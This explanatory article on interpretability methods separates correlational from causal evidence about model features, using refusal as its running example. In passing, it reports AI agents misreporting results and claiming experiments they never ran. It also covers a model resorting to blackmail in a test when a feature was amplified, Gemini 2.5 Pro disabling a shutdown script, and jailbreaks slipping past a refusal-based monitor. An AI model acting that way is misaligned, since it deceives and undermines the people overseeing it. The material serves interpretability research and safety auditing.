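# Training interpretability agents to avoid causal overclaiming from correlational evidence

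## How AI models explain other models, and when a claim is causal

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Language models now do part of this work on other language models. They describe a network's components, run experiments on them and write up the results. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help someone break into a computer. One quantity inside the network, a "feature", is active whenever the chatbot refuses and inactive when it answers. An AI agent with access to the chatbot's internals checks a few hundred cases, finds that the pattern holds, and reports that "this feature causes refusal".

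The agent has seen the feature activate when the chatbot refuses. The feature may produce the refusal, it may mark the request as dangerous while a different part of the network does the refusing, or it may respond to the apologetic phrasing of a refusal already under way. Any of these would produce the same cases the agent read, so the only way to distinguish them is to switch the feature off and see what the chatbot does next.

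Human researchers also use causal language before they have causal evidence. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for the features "responsible for refusal" in two small open models. The search used a single harmful request with a refusal as its answer, and picked out candidates by how often and how strongly each feature was active on the words of the refusal. This evidence is correlational, and the interventions came only after the candidates had been chosen.

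### What the explainers work with

The target model is the AI model that someone wants to explain or audit. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A neuron is a single unit of the network and has one activation for each word or word fragment. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers prefer to work with features, which are directions or units in the activations that they treat as standing for one concept each. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A label is a short, plain-language description of what a neuron or feature responds to or does, such as "apologies that open a refusal". An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's input or internals to see whether its behaviour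 changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input, and steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes.

Automated explainers come in three kinds. In one-shot labelling, a language model receives data that people chose, typically texts on which a feature is active, and writes a label in a single pass. An interpretability agent has tools and some freedom to use them. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that proposes hypotheses about a component, picks its next experiments and revises its hypotheses. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop for features. Some designs require causal evidence. For example, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit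 Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) is instructed to run a causal experiment before a component counts as explained. Auditing agents start from a target model's behaviour. They question the model, vary its prompts or inspect its internals to find anything concerning or hidden.

Every kind of explanation ends up as a few sentences of fluent English, and readers can't tell from the fluency what was done to produce it. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes this point about a neighbouring field, the inference of cause-and-effect diagrams from data. An agent can usefully summarise the literature and suggest likely mechanisms, but this doesn't add causal evidence, which has to come from the data, the stated assumptions and the procedure.

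### Three levels of question

The standard way to sort such claims comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) divides questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

*Association* describes which things tend to occur together. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. For example, shoppers who buy toothpaste may be more likely to buy floss, and sales records are enough to check whether they are.

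*Intervention* concerns the effects of an action. It is written P(y | do(x), z), the probability of y when someone sets x to a value and then observes z. An example is how sales would change if a shop doubled its price. We cannot work this out from past records alone, because whatever led the shop to raise prices before may also have affected sales.

*Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in one particular case had something been different. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. Pearl's example is what Joe's salary would be had he finished college, given his actual salary and his two years of college.

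We can use information from a higher level to answer questions at the levels below it, but never the reverse. More data of the same kind, such as another billion sales records, does not help.

Here h is an activation or feature of the target model and y is the model's behaviour, with y = 1 when it refuses. An invented example shows how widely p(y | h) and p(y | do(h)) can differ. Suppose a model is given 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and an early layer detects the harm. That detection switches on the feature and, by a separate route, triggers the refusal. The model then refuses every time the feature is on and never when it is off, so the two are perfectly correlated. Setting the feature to zero on all 1,000 prompts still leaves 500 refusals, because the other route is intact. In a second model, where the refusal runs through the feature, the observed correlation is identical, but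 the same ablation reduces refusals from 500 to none.

### The refusal example, level by level

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Pearl's levels to interpretability, and refusal is their running example.

An activation h is associated with refusal y if it carries any information about it, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). A researcher who finds such an association may say that refusal is decodable from this layer, because an outside classifier can predict it from the activation. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the model represents refusal there, or the even stronger claim that the layer computes refusal. The strength of an association can also be a poor guide to causation. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), seven features in a small model tracked the difference between refusals and wrong answers.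 The feature that tracked it best responded to a hedging phrase, while the feature linked to the refusal's opening word, the word that carried the causal effect, ranked fourth.

At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference supports the claim that intervening on h changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this sort. The researchers ranked features by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, took the top ten, and steered the model along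 their average direction. On a test set built so that Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT refused half of each kind of prompt without steering, steering raised refusals of harmful prompts to between 71% and 100%, depending on the category of refusal that supplied the features. Directions made from random features had much weaker effects, so the selected features do affect refusal. But refusals of harmless prompts rose almost as far, to between 65% and 100%, which looks more like a general push towards refusing than the process by which the model decides what to refuse. The paper describes its interventions on refusal directions as meant to test relevance "rather than to establish causal mediation".

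The counterfactual question concerns a single conversation. Suppose a jailbreak worked, so that on prompt x₀, with activation h₀, the model gave a harmful answer y₀. The researcher wants to find another activation value h̃ that would have made the model refuse, meaning that y_{h←h̃}(x₀) is a refusal. An answer supports a claim about that run only. Joshi and colleagues apply a strict standard to such claims, based on a three-step procedure from Pearl. The researcher infers the hidden factors that produced the observed run, changes the activation, and then computes the new outcome with those hidden factors held fixed. They argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, so most findings that the field calls "counterfactual" are actually interventional.

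That may be too strict for a neural network. Nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with the same random seed and one activation changed. If the claim is only that this value in this place would have produced a refusal, the second run settles it, and the paper's codebook places patching on a single prompt at the counterfactual level. A claim that names a concept, such as "had the model not recognised the request as harmful, it would have complied", is harder to establish because the new value may have altered several things besides that recognition. Joshi and colleagues' list of open questions includes when patching amounts to a true counterfactual.

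### What each method supports

The same paper sorts common methods by the evidence they yield and the wording people tend to use when describing them. The table combines the paper's main classification with patterns from the codebook.

| Method | Typical wording | Level of the evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | "These are the model's concepts" | Association | A sparse set of features that rebuilds the activations well; other sets might do so too |
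| Automatic label | "This feature is the concept in the label" | Association | The label predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) | "The model encodes X" | Association | X can be read off the activations |
| Circuit discovery (a search for the components behind a behaviour) | "This is the circuit for the behaviour" | Intervention | Changing these components changes behaviour on the prompts tested |
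| Steering | "This direction controls the concept" | Intervention | Adding the direction shifts the behaviour |

Language models produce feature labels in bulk, and researchers usually check a label by testing whether it predicts the feature's activations. A label can pass this test perfectly even if the feature has no effect on what the model writes. The test can therefore support the label "active on refusals" but not "causes refusals", and the two are easy to confuse in a list of thousands of labels.

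In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared wording with method for 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported, and 12.4% were two levels too high. These figures are uncertain, partly because they depend on the annotator. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the main annotation under human oversight, and when seven models repeated it from a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Hedged claims ("may encode") were scored as if they were unhedged. The results also depend heavily on how single verbs are classified. The codebook places "encodes" at the counterfactual level, while the paper's checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. As Joshi and colleagues state, the study measures how a reader could interpret the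 wording. It doesn't test whether the findings themselves are wrong.

### Estimands and identifiability

In causal inference, an *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer a question. "Does this feature cause refusal?" has no single estimand, because it could mean the average change in refusal rate on a given set of prompts when the feature is set to zero, the change when the feature is doubled, or the outcome for one jailbroken conversation. An agent that has not chosen an estimand cannot tell whether its experiment measured the right quantity.

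An estimand is *identifiable* when the evidence and assumptions together allow only one answer. In the invented example above, the effect of switching off the feature is not identifiable from observation, since two differently wired models give the same observations but different effects. Further assumptions can sometimes make an effect identifiable. If a third variable z is the only common cause of x and y, and we have measured it, then P(y | do(x)) equals the sum over z of P(y | x, z)P(z). This formula compares cases with the same value of z, then averages over the values of z. It can't be used in our example because the feature is on for every harmful prompt, which leaves no harmful prompts with the feature off to put into the sum. The agent therefore has to intervene, which is far easier with a network than with a patient or an economy.

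A causal claim may go beyond what an intervention can establish, because more than one explanation can fit the result. If two circuits can each produce a refusal, finding one of them does not make it "the" mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good score on a test of an explanation is consistent with that explanation being true, but often with rival explanations too. Conclusions from patching depend on the swapped activation not triggering a normally dormant pathway. Claims about SAE features depend on the autoencoder having found the model's own features rather than one of many equally good ways of dividing up the activations. That assumption looks doubtful, since Lin and Liu report that earlier researchers found about a third of a larger SAE's features missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Their audit of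 ten well-known papers found no section that sets out such assumptions. They report the same for thirty more papers, but the coders worked from the titles and abstracts of those, which would rarely mention such a section.

### Three forms of overclaiming

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion that is stronger in kind or wider in scope than the evidence supports. The agent in the opening example made a claim at the wrong level because it observed an association but reported the effect of an intervention it never performed.

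A causal claim can be made at the right level and still be too broad. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that ablating one set of 250 features in Gemma-2-9B-IT cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 55%, while ablating random features changed nothing. Concluding that "these features contribute to refusal" would overclaim, because the model still refused 100% of self-reference prompts. Ablating a different set of 250 features cut refusals of self-reference prompts to 35% but left refusals of harmful prompts at 95%. The 35% came from a classifier that looks for stock refusal phrases. Grading by another language model showed that most of the change was from formal refusals to polite deflections, with little more disclosed. An honest report would name the features, the prompts and the measure of refusal. Joad and colleagues found the same limit with directions. Removing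 one derived from safety refusals sharply reduced refusals of that type, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities.

The remaining form is reporting a test that the agent did not run. The best evidence on this comes from agents that do general scientific research, not interpretability. On one recent benchmark, only 21 of 135 agent-written papers passed an integrity check, and the benchmark paper attributes most of the failures to claims of work that was never done or to numbers that contradicted the record. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from the same benchmark by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. An interpretability agent would make the equivalent error if it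 reported a true ablation result for feature A as a result for feature B. A check that only searches the logs for the number would usually miss this error. In the labelled sample, such a check accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed values.

Agents do not always overclaim. In the two projects studied in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers who read the code and the raw model calls found no experiments hidden or misrepresented to favour a conclusion. The agents began with marketable claims but abandoned them in favour of negative results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught each case before the final draft. Two projects are a small sample, but they suggest that overclaiming depends a good deal on how people set up the agents.

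Causal overclaims can do practical harm because non-specialists also read these reports and act on them. Suppose a developer reads that a feature causes refusal, and builds a monitor that raises an alarm when a harmful request arrives and the feature stays inactive. If the feature only tracks the apologetic wording of refusals, a jailbreak that makes the model apologise first and then comply will not set off the alarm. Or suppose an auditing agent reports that a certain phrase in the prompt makes the model deceive users, when the real trigger is something else that accompanied the phrase in the agent's examples. A developer who trains the model on that phrase will leave the real trigger in place. Joshi and colleagues worry that readers outside the field will take "encodes" literally as such claims feed into safety decisions. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026)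 gives better safety audits as a reason to withhold claims about a component's role until a matching intervention has tested them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the people who act on an agent's report often never see its code or logs. Teaching agents to write "is correlated with" everywhere would not help these readers much either, because someone deciding whether to remove a component or rely on it as an alarm needs to know what happens when it changes.

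## Labels for neurons and features, and scores based on prediction

Researchers used to label neurons by hand after reading through examples, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead. It labelled all 307,200 neurons in the main layers of GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller model, and helped to grade the labels. Most automatic labelling since has followed the same pattern.

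### From top activations to a score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. The team ran 60,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or word fragment), and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation written beside each token, and asked for a short description. They then used GPT-4 as a simulator, giving it the description and some new excerpts without the activations, and it predicted how active the neuron would be on each token.

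The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

score = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The formula has no term for what the target model writes.

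When OpenAI announced *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, it reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels were poor. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Lee and colleagues got about 0.12 when they repeated the procedure with a weaker simulator on neurons drawn at random from all 48 layers. The thousand best labels scored between 0.83 and 0.98, but most were for neurons in the first few layers. Bills and colleagues raised the average to 0.718 by labeling directions in layer 10 instead of individual neurons, and adjusting those directions until the labels fitted well.

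The OpenAI team did not present the labels as causal, and warned in its announcement that the method describes a neuron in terms of the input text "without saying anything about its downstream effects". A neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, but its label would be "full stops" in both cases. The team added that even a high-scoring label could fail on unusual text, because such labels are "simply describing a correlation".

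Correlation scoring is still in use. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published labels for every neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with a simulator trained for the purpose. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, label neurons with several language-model agents because many neurons respond to more than one thing. One agent drafts broad descriptions, another splits them into single conditions, a clustering step groups the conditions by meaning, and a final agent rewrites the description of each group. In each of up to five rounds, the final agent proposes eight candidates and keeps the one with the highest correlation. The final average scores for three open models were between 0.39 and 0.66, of which the rewriting contributed roughly 0.05 to 0.10.

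NeuronScope prompts its drafting agent for features of the text "that cause the neuron to strongly activate", but gives it only excerpts on which the neuron is active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B received three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. An earlier label for the same neuron lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn and similar towns, often mentioned alongside a university. In such excerpts, the town, the university and the country appear together. To find out which of them activates the neuron, someone would have to edit the sentences, for example by removing the university or moving the town to Portugal. Finding out how the neuron affects the output would require changing the neuron itself.

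### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with simpler tests. They reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive nearly all the time, so a good label mainly needs to tell active cases from inactive ones. The tests are now part of Delphi, an open-source library that at least one later interpretability agent builds on.

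In detection, a language model reads the label and a handful of excerpts and picks out the excerpts on which the feature should be active. If the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, the model should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski but not one about the names of the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Fuzzing is a similar test for individual words. The model sees excerpts with some words marked and judges whether the feature is active on those words. If the marked word is "about" in a sentence on football coaches, the right answer is no. A label that gets the word right but the context wrong tends to do well on fuzzing and less well on detection, so it helps to run both.

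Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each, with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. The cheaper methods don't seem much worse. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Detection and fuzzing also include many excerpts on which the feature is inactive, which exposes labels that are too broad. But Paulo and colleagues call these scores "correlational" too, since they measure only how well a label predicts activations.

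### A high score without an effect

A label can get a high prediction score whatever effect its feature has on the model's output. In an invented example, a feature has the label "apologies that open a refusal". Its activations are 8, 10, 6 and 8 on four test passages with such an apology, and 0 on four passages without one. The simulator predicts 10 for each apology and 0 for everything else. The correlation is 160 / √(136 × 200), or about 0.97, and the label would score 8 out of 8 on a detection test.

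Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score r = b + w × h, where h is the feature's activation, b is the contribution of everything else, and w is a fixed weight. Setting the feature to zero changes r by −w × h. If w is 0.5, the ablation lowers r by 4 on a passage where h is 8. If w is 0, the ablation does not change r. The label scores 0.97 in both networks, because the test passages are fixed and the network computes h before applying w.

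Labels can score well even when there is no learned behaviour to explain. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied automatic labelling to sparse autoencoders trained on untrained networks with random weights, and found that the labels could still get high scores. A random network turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond reliably to one word, and a label that names the word will predict the feature's activity. The label is accurate, but it reflects the text more than anything the network has learned. A score therefore means little without a comparison to the score from an untrained network, which is one of several statistical controls for interpretability findings.

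Trained models contain less extreme cases. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Both have top examples about green and directly promote green-related words. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second does not change it. The second feature turned out to deal with the codes that web pages use for colours. When the question was the hex value of green, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A reader could not have predicted from the label "green" which of the two prompts the second feature would affect.

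Anthropic then tried this on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates and scored 0.457 from the top activating examples alone, where 0 means it always put the right feature first and 0.5 is chance. Adding a list of the later features that each candidate feeds into improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words that each candidate promotes improved it to 0.355. The test is small, and it is deliberately hard because Anthropic picked features that looked alike. An auditor choosing among near-identical labels faces the same problem. For example, among several features related to "desperation", only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when researchers amplified it.

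### Testing the 2023 labels by intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the OpenAI labels in two ways. Their observational mode treats a label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and nothing else. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the released data. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things the label covers, and they searched a large corpus for other text on which the neuron was active.

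The neurons were active on 64% of the cases that their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active (the recall). The F1 score was 0.56. Labels assigned to random neurons scored 0.00, so the labels do contain information, but one neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday and not to Thursday. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). However, every label in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range weakens the evidence against the simulation score.

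A label that is half wrong can score well because the simulation score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" would reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score.

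In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues treat the label as a claim that the neuron carries the concept through the model's computation. They choose tasks that the model solves and whose answers depend on the concept. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They then rerun the prompt, but give the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the answer changes as predicted.

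They did this for concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the labels. Since a single neuron might be too weak to matter, they swapped groups ranging from 1% of a layer's neurons to all of them. They compared three ways of choosing the group: by label and score, at random, and by how closely each neuron's activations tracked the concept in the test prompts. On most tasks, choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing them at random. For numbers, it worked better than random choice but still far worse than choosing by activations.

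This test is harsh on the labels, because the people who wrote them had said they did not know the neurons' downstream effects. It is a fair test of how people use the labels, because editing and steering both rely on those effects. Choosing neurons by their activations is also a correlational method, but it worked. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Correlations measured carefully on the relevant prompts can therefore be a good guide to where to intervene. The labels were a poor guide, perhaps because they were vague summaries of five excerpts. But even the groups chosen by activation contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

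### Ablation scores

Bills and colleagues had a more demanding score of their own. In ablation scoring, the researcher overwrites the neuron's activation with the simulator's prediction and measures how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

ablation score = 1 − E[D(m(x, h := s(x)), m(x))] / E[D(m(x, h := μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, s(x) is the predicted activation, μ is the neuron's average activation, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means the prediction can replace the neuron without changing the output, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the constant μ. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so the OpenAI team mostly used correlation, which they considered a reasonable proxy.

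Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted the score to image classifiers by measuring the change in the classifier's loss. They first measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that labels usually describe, by setting each neuron in ResNet-50, a standard network, to zero in turn and recording the change on every test image. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, 0.2% of the total, accounted for only 1.5% of its effect. Reaching 77% took half of all the images. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones, so a label based on its top images would omit the dogs.

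Their alternative describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The description of the same neuron begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. In the last block of ResNet-50, these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 and an ablation score of 0.073, compared with correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 and ablation scores of 0.014 to 0.022 for three earlier labelling methods. Oikarinen and Weng note that the OpenAI labels also scored close to zero on ablation when the test text was random.

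Oikarinen and Weng found that the ablation score rises roughly quadratically with correlation, so a correlation of 0.38 can correspond to an ablation score of only 0.073. A rough calculation explains why. A prediction with correlation ρ leaves an error √(1 − ρ²) times that of always guessing the average. If the change in output is proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.377, this gives 0.074, close to the measured 0.073, but the formula's estimates are too low for the three earlier methods.

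So the ablation score is mostly another measure of how well the label predicts activations, with more weight on the inputs where mistakes matter. It doesn't measure the size of the neuron's effect, because the division cancels it out. A neuron with a tiny effect can score as well as one with a large effect, and for the feature with w = 0 in the example above, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The score also doesn't test whether the neuron pushes the output towards the concept in its label.

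### Describing features by their effects

A label can instead be based on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual labels from top-activating text with two alternatives. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The result is a list of tokens that the feature would promote or suppress if nothing else acted on it, which a language model turns into a description. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random snippets of text, forces the feature to a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. The paper classes VocabProj as correlative, because it uses only the weights and runs no experiment, and TokenChange as a causal intervention.

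One of their features is active on sentences about business and competition, but turning it up makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. In a hand-checked sample of 100 features, the input-based and output-based descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one description was broader than the other or the two described different parts of the same role.

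The researchers then graded every label twice. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should and should not activate the feature. For the output test, the target model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the feature turned up, and a judge (a language model that grades another model's output) had to pick which of three sets of texts matched the label. The other two sets came from other features. Labels from top-activating text scored higher than output-based labels on the input test and lower on the output test, often by wide margins. The labels from Choi and colleagues, which had been selected by simulation score for how well they predicted activations, did best on the input test but still scored lower than the output-based labels on the output test. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

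Paulo and colleagues approached the same problem with an intervention score. A language model reads text that the target model wrote with the feature altered, and the score is how much more probable the label becomes than after ordinary text:

intervention score = E[log p(label | altered text)] − E[log p(label | ordinary text)]

Intervention scores can only be compared between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself in a way that is trivial to describe. In one late layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, when a feature's ordinary label did worse on fuzzing, the label based on its effects tended to have a slightly better intervention score. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. Filtering by detection score would discard this feature, even though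 its effect is easy to describe.

Output-based labels also have gaps. They are limited to what the model's vocabulary can express, so they are poorly suited to a feature that tracks position in a sentence, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy. Forcing a feature to a high value on "I think" shows what the feature can do at that value, but not whether the model relies on it at its normal strength on the prompts where it is normally active.

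### The case for legible neurons

Much of this evidence against labels comes from GPT-2 XL. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field drew the wrong conclusion from models like it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he recalls that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, he counts "poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He found that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain obscure. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

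He says neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures usually started with one idea and expanded from it. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A labeller given only the finished neuron would report two unrelated meanings. Better tools and better-designed networks explain much of the rest of the improvement. When he retrained an old image classifier with ordinary architectural changes, nearly all the neurons in its last layer, which had been almost entirely unreadable, became easy to interpret.

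If this is right, it strengthens the case for automatic labels in a way that better scores alone could not. Neurons are parts of the model, while the features of a sparse autoencoder may not be ones the model uses. Ablating a neuron changes the model directly, without the reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder introduces. A legible neuron would then be both easy to describe and a well-defined target for experiments.

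The 90% figure is still mostly evidence of association. It measures how often the cases that activate a neuron fit one description, and Cammarata says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He calls the essay a working hypothesis. The essay gives an example of why the output matters. A neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

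A separate study by Anthropic Fellows in November 2026 found that neurons chosen partly by automated descriptions steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods trained for steering. This interventional evidence supports the claim that changing the chosen neurons changes the behaviour. It goes against what Huang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, where neurons chosen by label did little better than random ones. However, the descriptions were only part of the selection method, and the GPT-2 XL results showed that activations alone can lead to neurons with large effects. Measuring how much the descriptions contributed therefore requires a comparison with neurons that the same procedure would choose without them.

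## What interventions show and what they leave open

Researchers commonly intervene on a model in four ways. Let m(x) be a measure of the model's behaviour on prompt x, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. As before, h is the activation under study, and E is an average over prompts.

### Four interventions and their effect sizes

In an ablation, the researcher runs the model normally, then runs it again with h set to zero:

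ablation effect = E[m(x)] − E[m(x; h := 0)]

A common variant replaces h with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled than using zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations (SAE features are an exception, since zero means the feature is inactive). Both methods remove everything the component carries. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a single activation may hold the language of the sentence, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location, and losing any of these could make the answer wrong.

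Activation patching is more selective because it uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher saves the activations from "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on "The Louvre is in", and overwrites one activation with the saved value. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information about the landmark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the four choices behind such an experiment: a clean prompt x, a corrupted prompt x̃, a place in the network, and a metric. The usual metric is the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores that the model gives to the two answers. The effect size is the share of the gap that the patch restores:

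share restored = [m(x̃; h := h(x)) − m(x̃)] / [m(x) − m(x̃)]

If the score for Rome minus the score for Paris is +4 on the Colosseum prompt, −4 on the Louvre prompt and +2 after the patch, the share restored is 6/8, or 0.75. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses a similar scale for damage, where 1.0 means patching the component removes the original preference entirely.

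Steering adds a direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations:

steering effect = E[m(x; h := h + αv)] − E[m(x)]

The result depends on the intervention strength α, so testing one value gives only one point on a curve. Almost any large intervention disturbs a model, so the relevant comparison is with an equally large intervention in a random direction.

A prompt edit changes the text from x to x′ and leaves the network unchanged. The effect is P(y | x′) − P(y | x), which the researcher estimates by sampling several answers to each version. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind, describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing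 the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown takes absolute precedence, the model always complied.

The choice of metric can make the same effect look large or negligible. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to an answer's raw score (its logit) may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Counts of right answers or refusals are coarser, because they miss a component that contributes without changing the outcome. The logit difference, the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, avoids both problems, but a patch that damages the model can increase the difference by lowering the wrong answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

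### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can go in either direction. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Ablation also tests necessity, while steering is closer to a test of sufficiency.

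Noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose a behaviour requires both components A and B. Corrupting either one (noising) breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a corrupted run (denoising) doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A or B brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still works. In the second case, an agent that only ablated components one at a time would report that neither matters.

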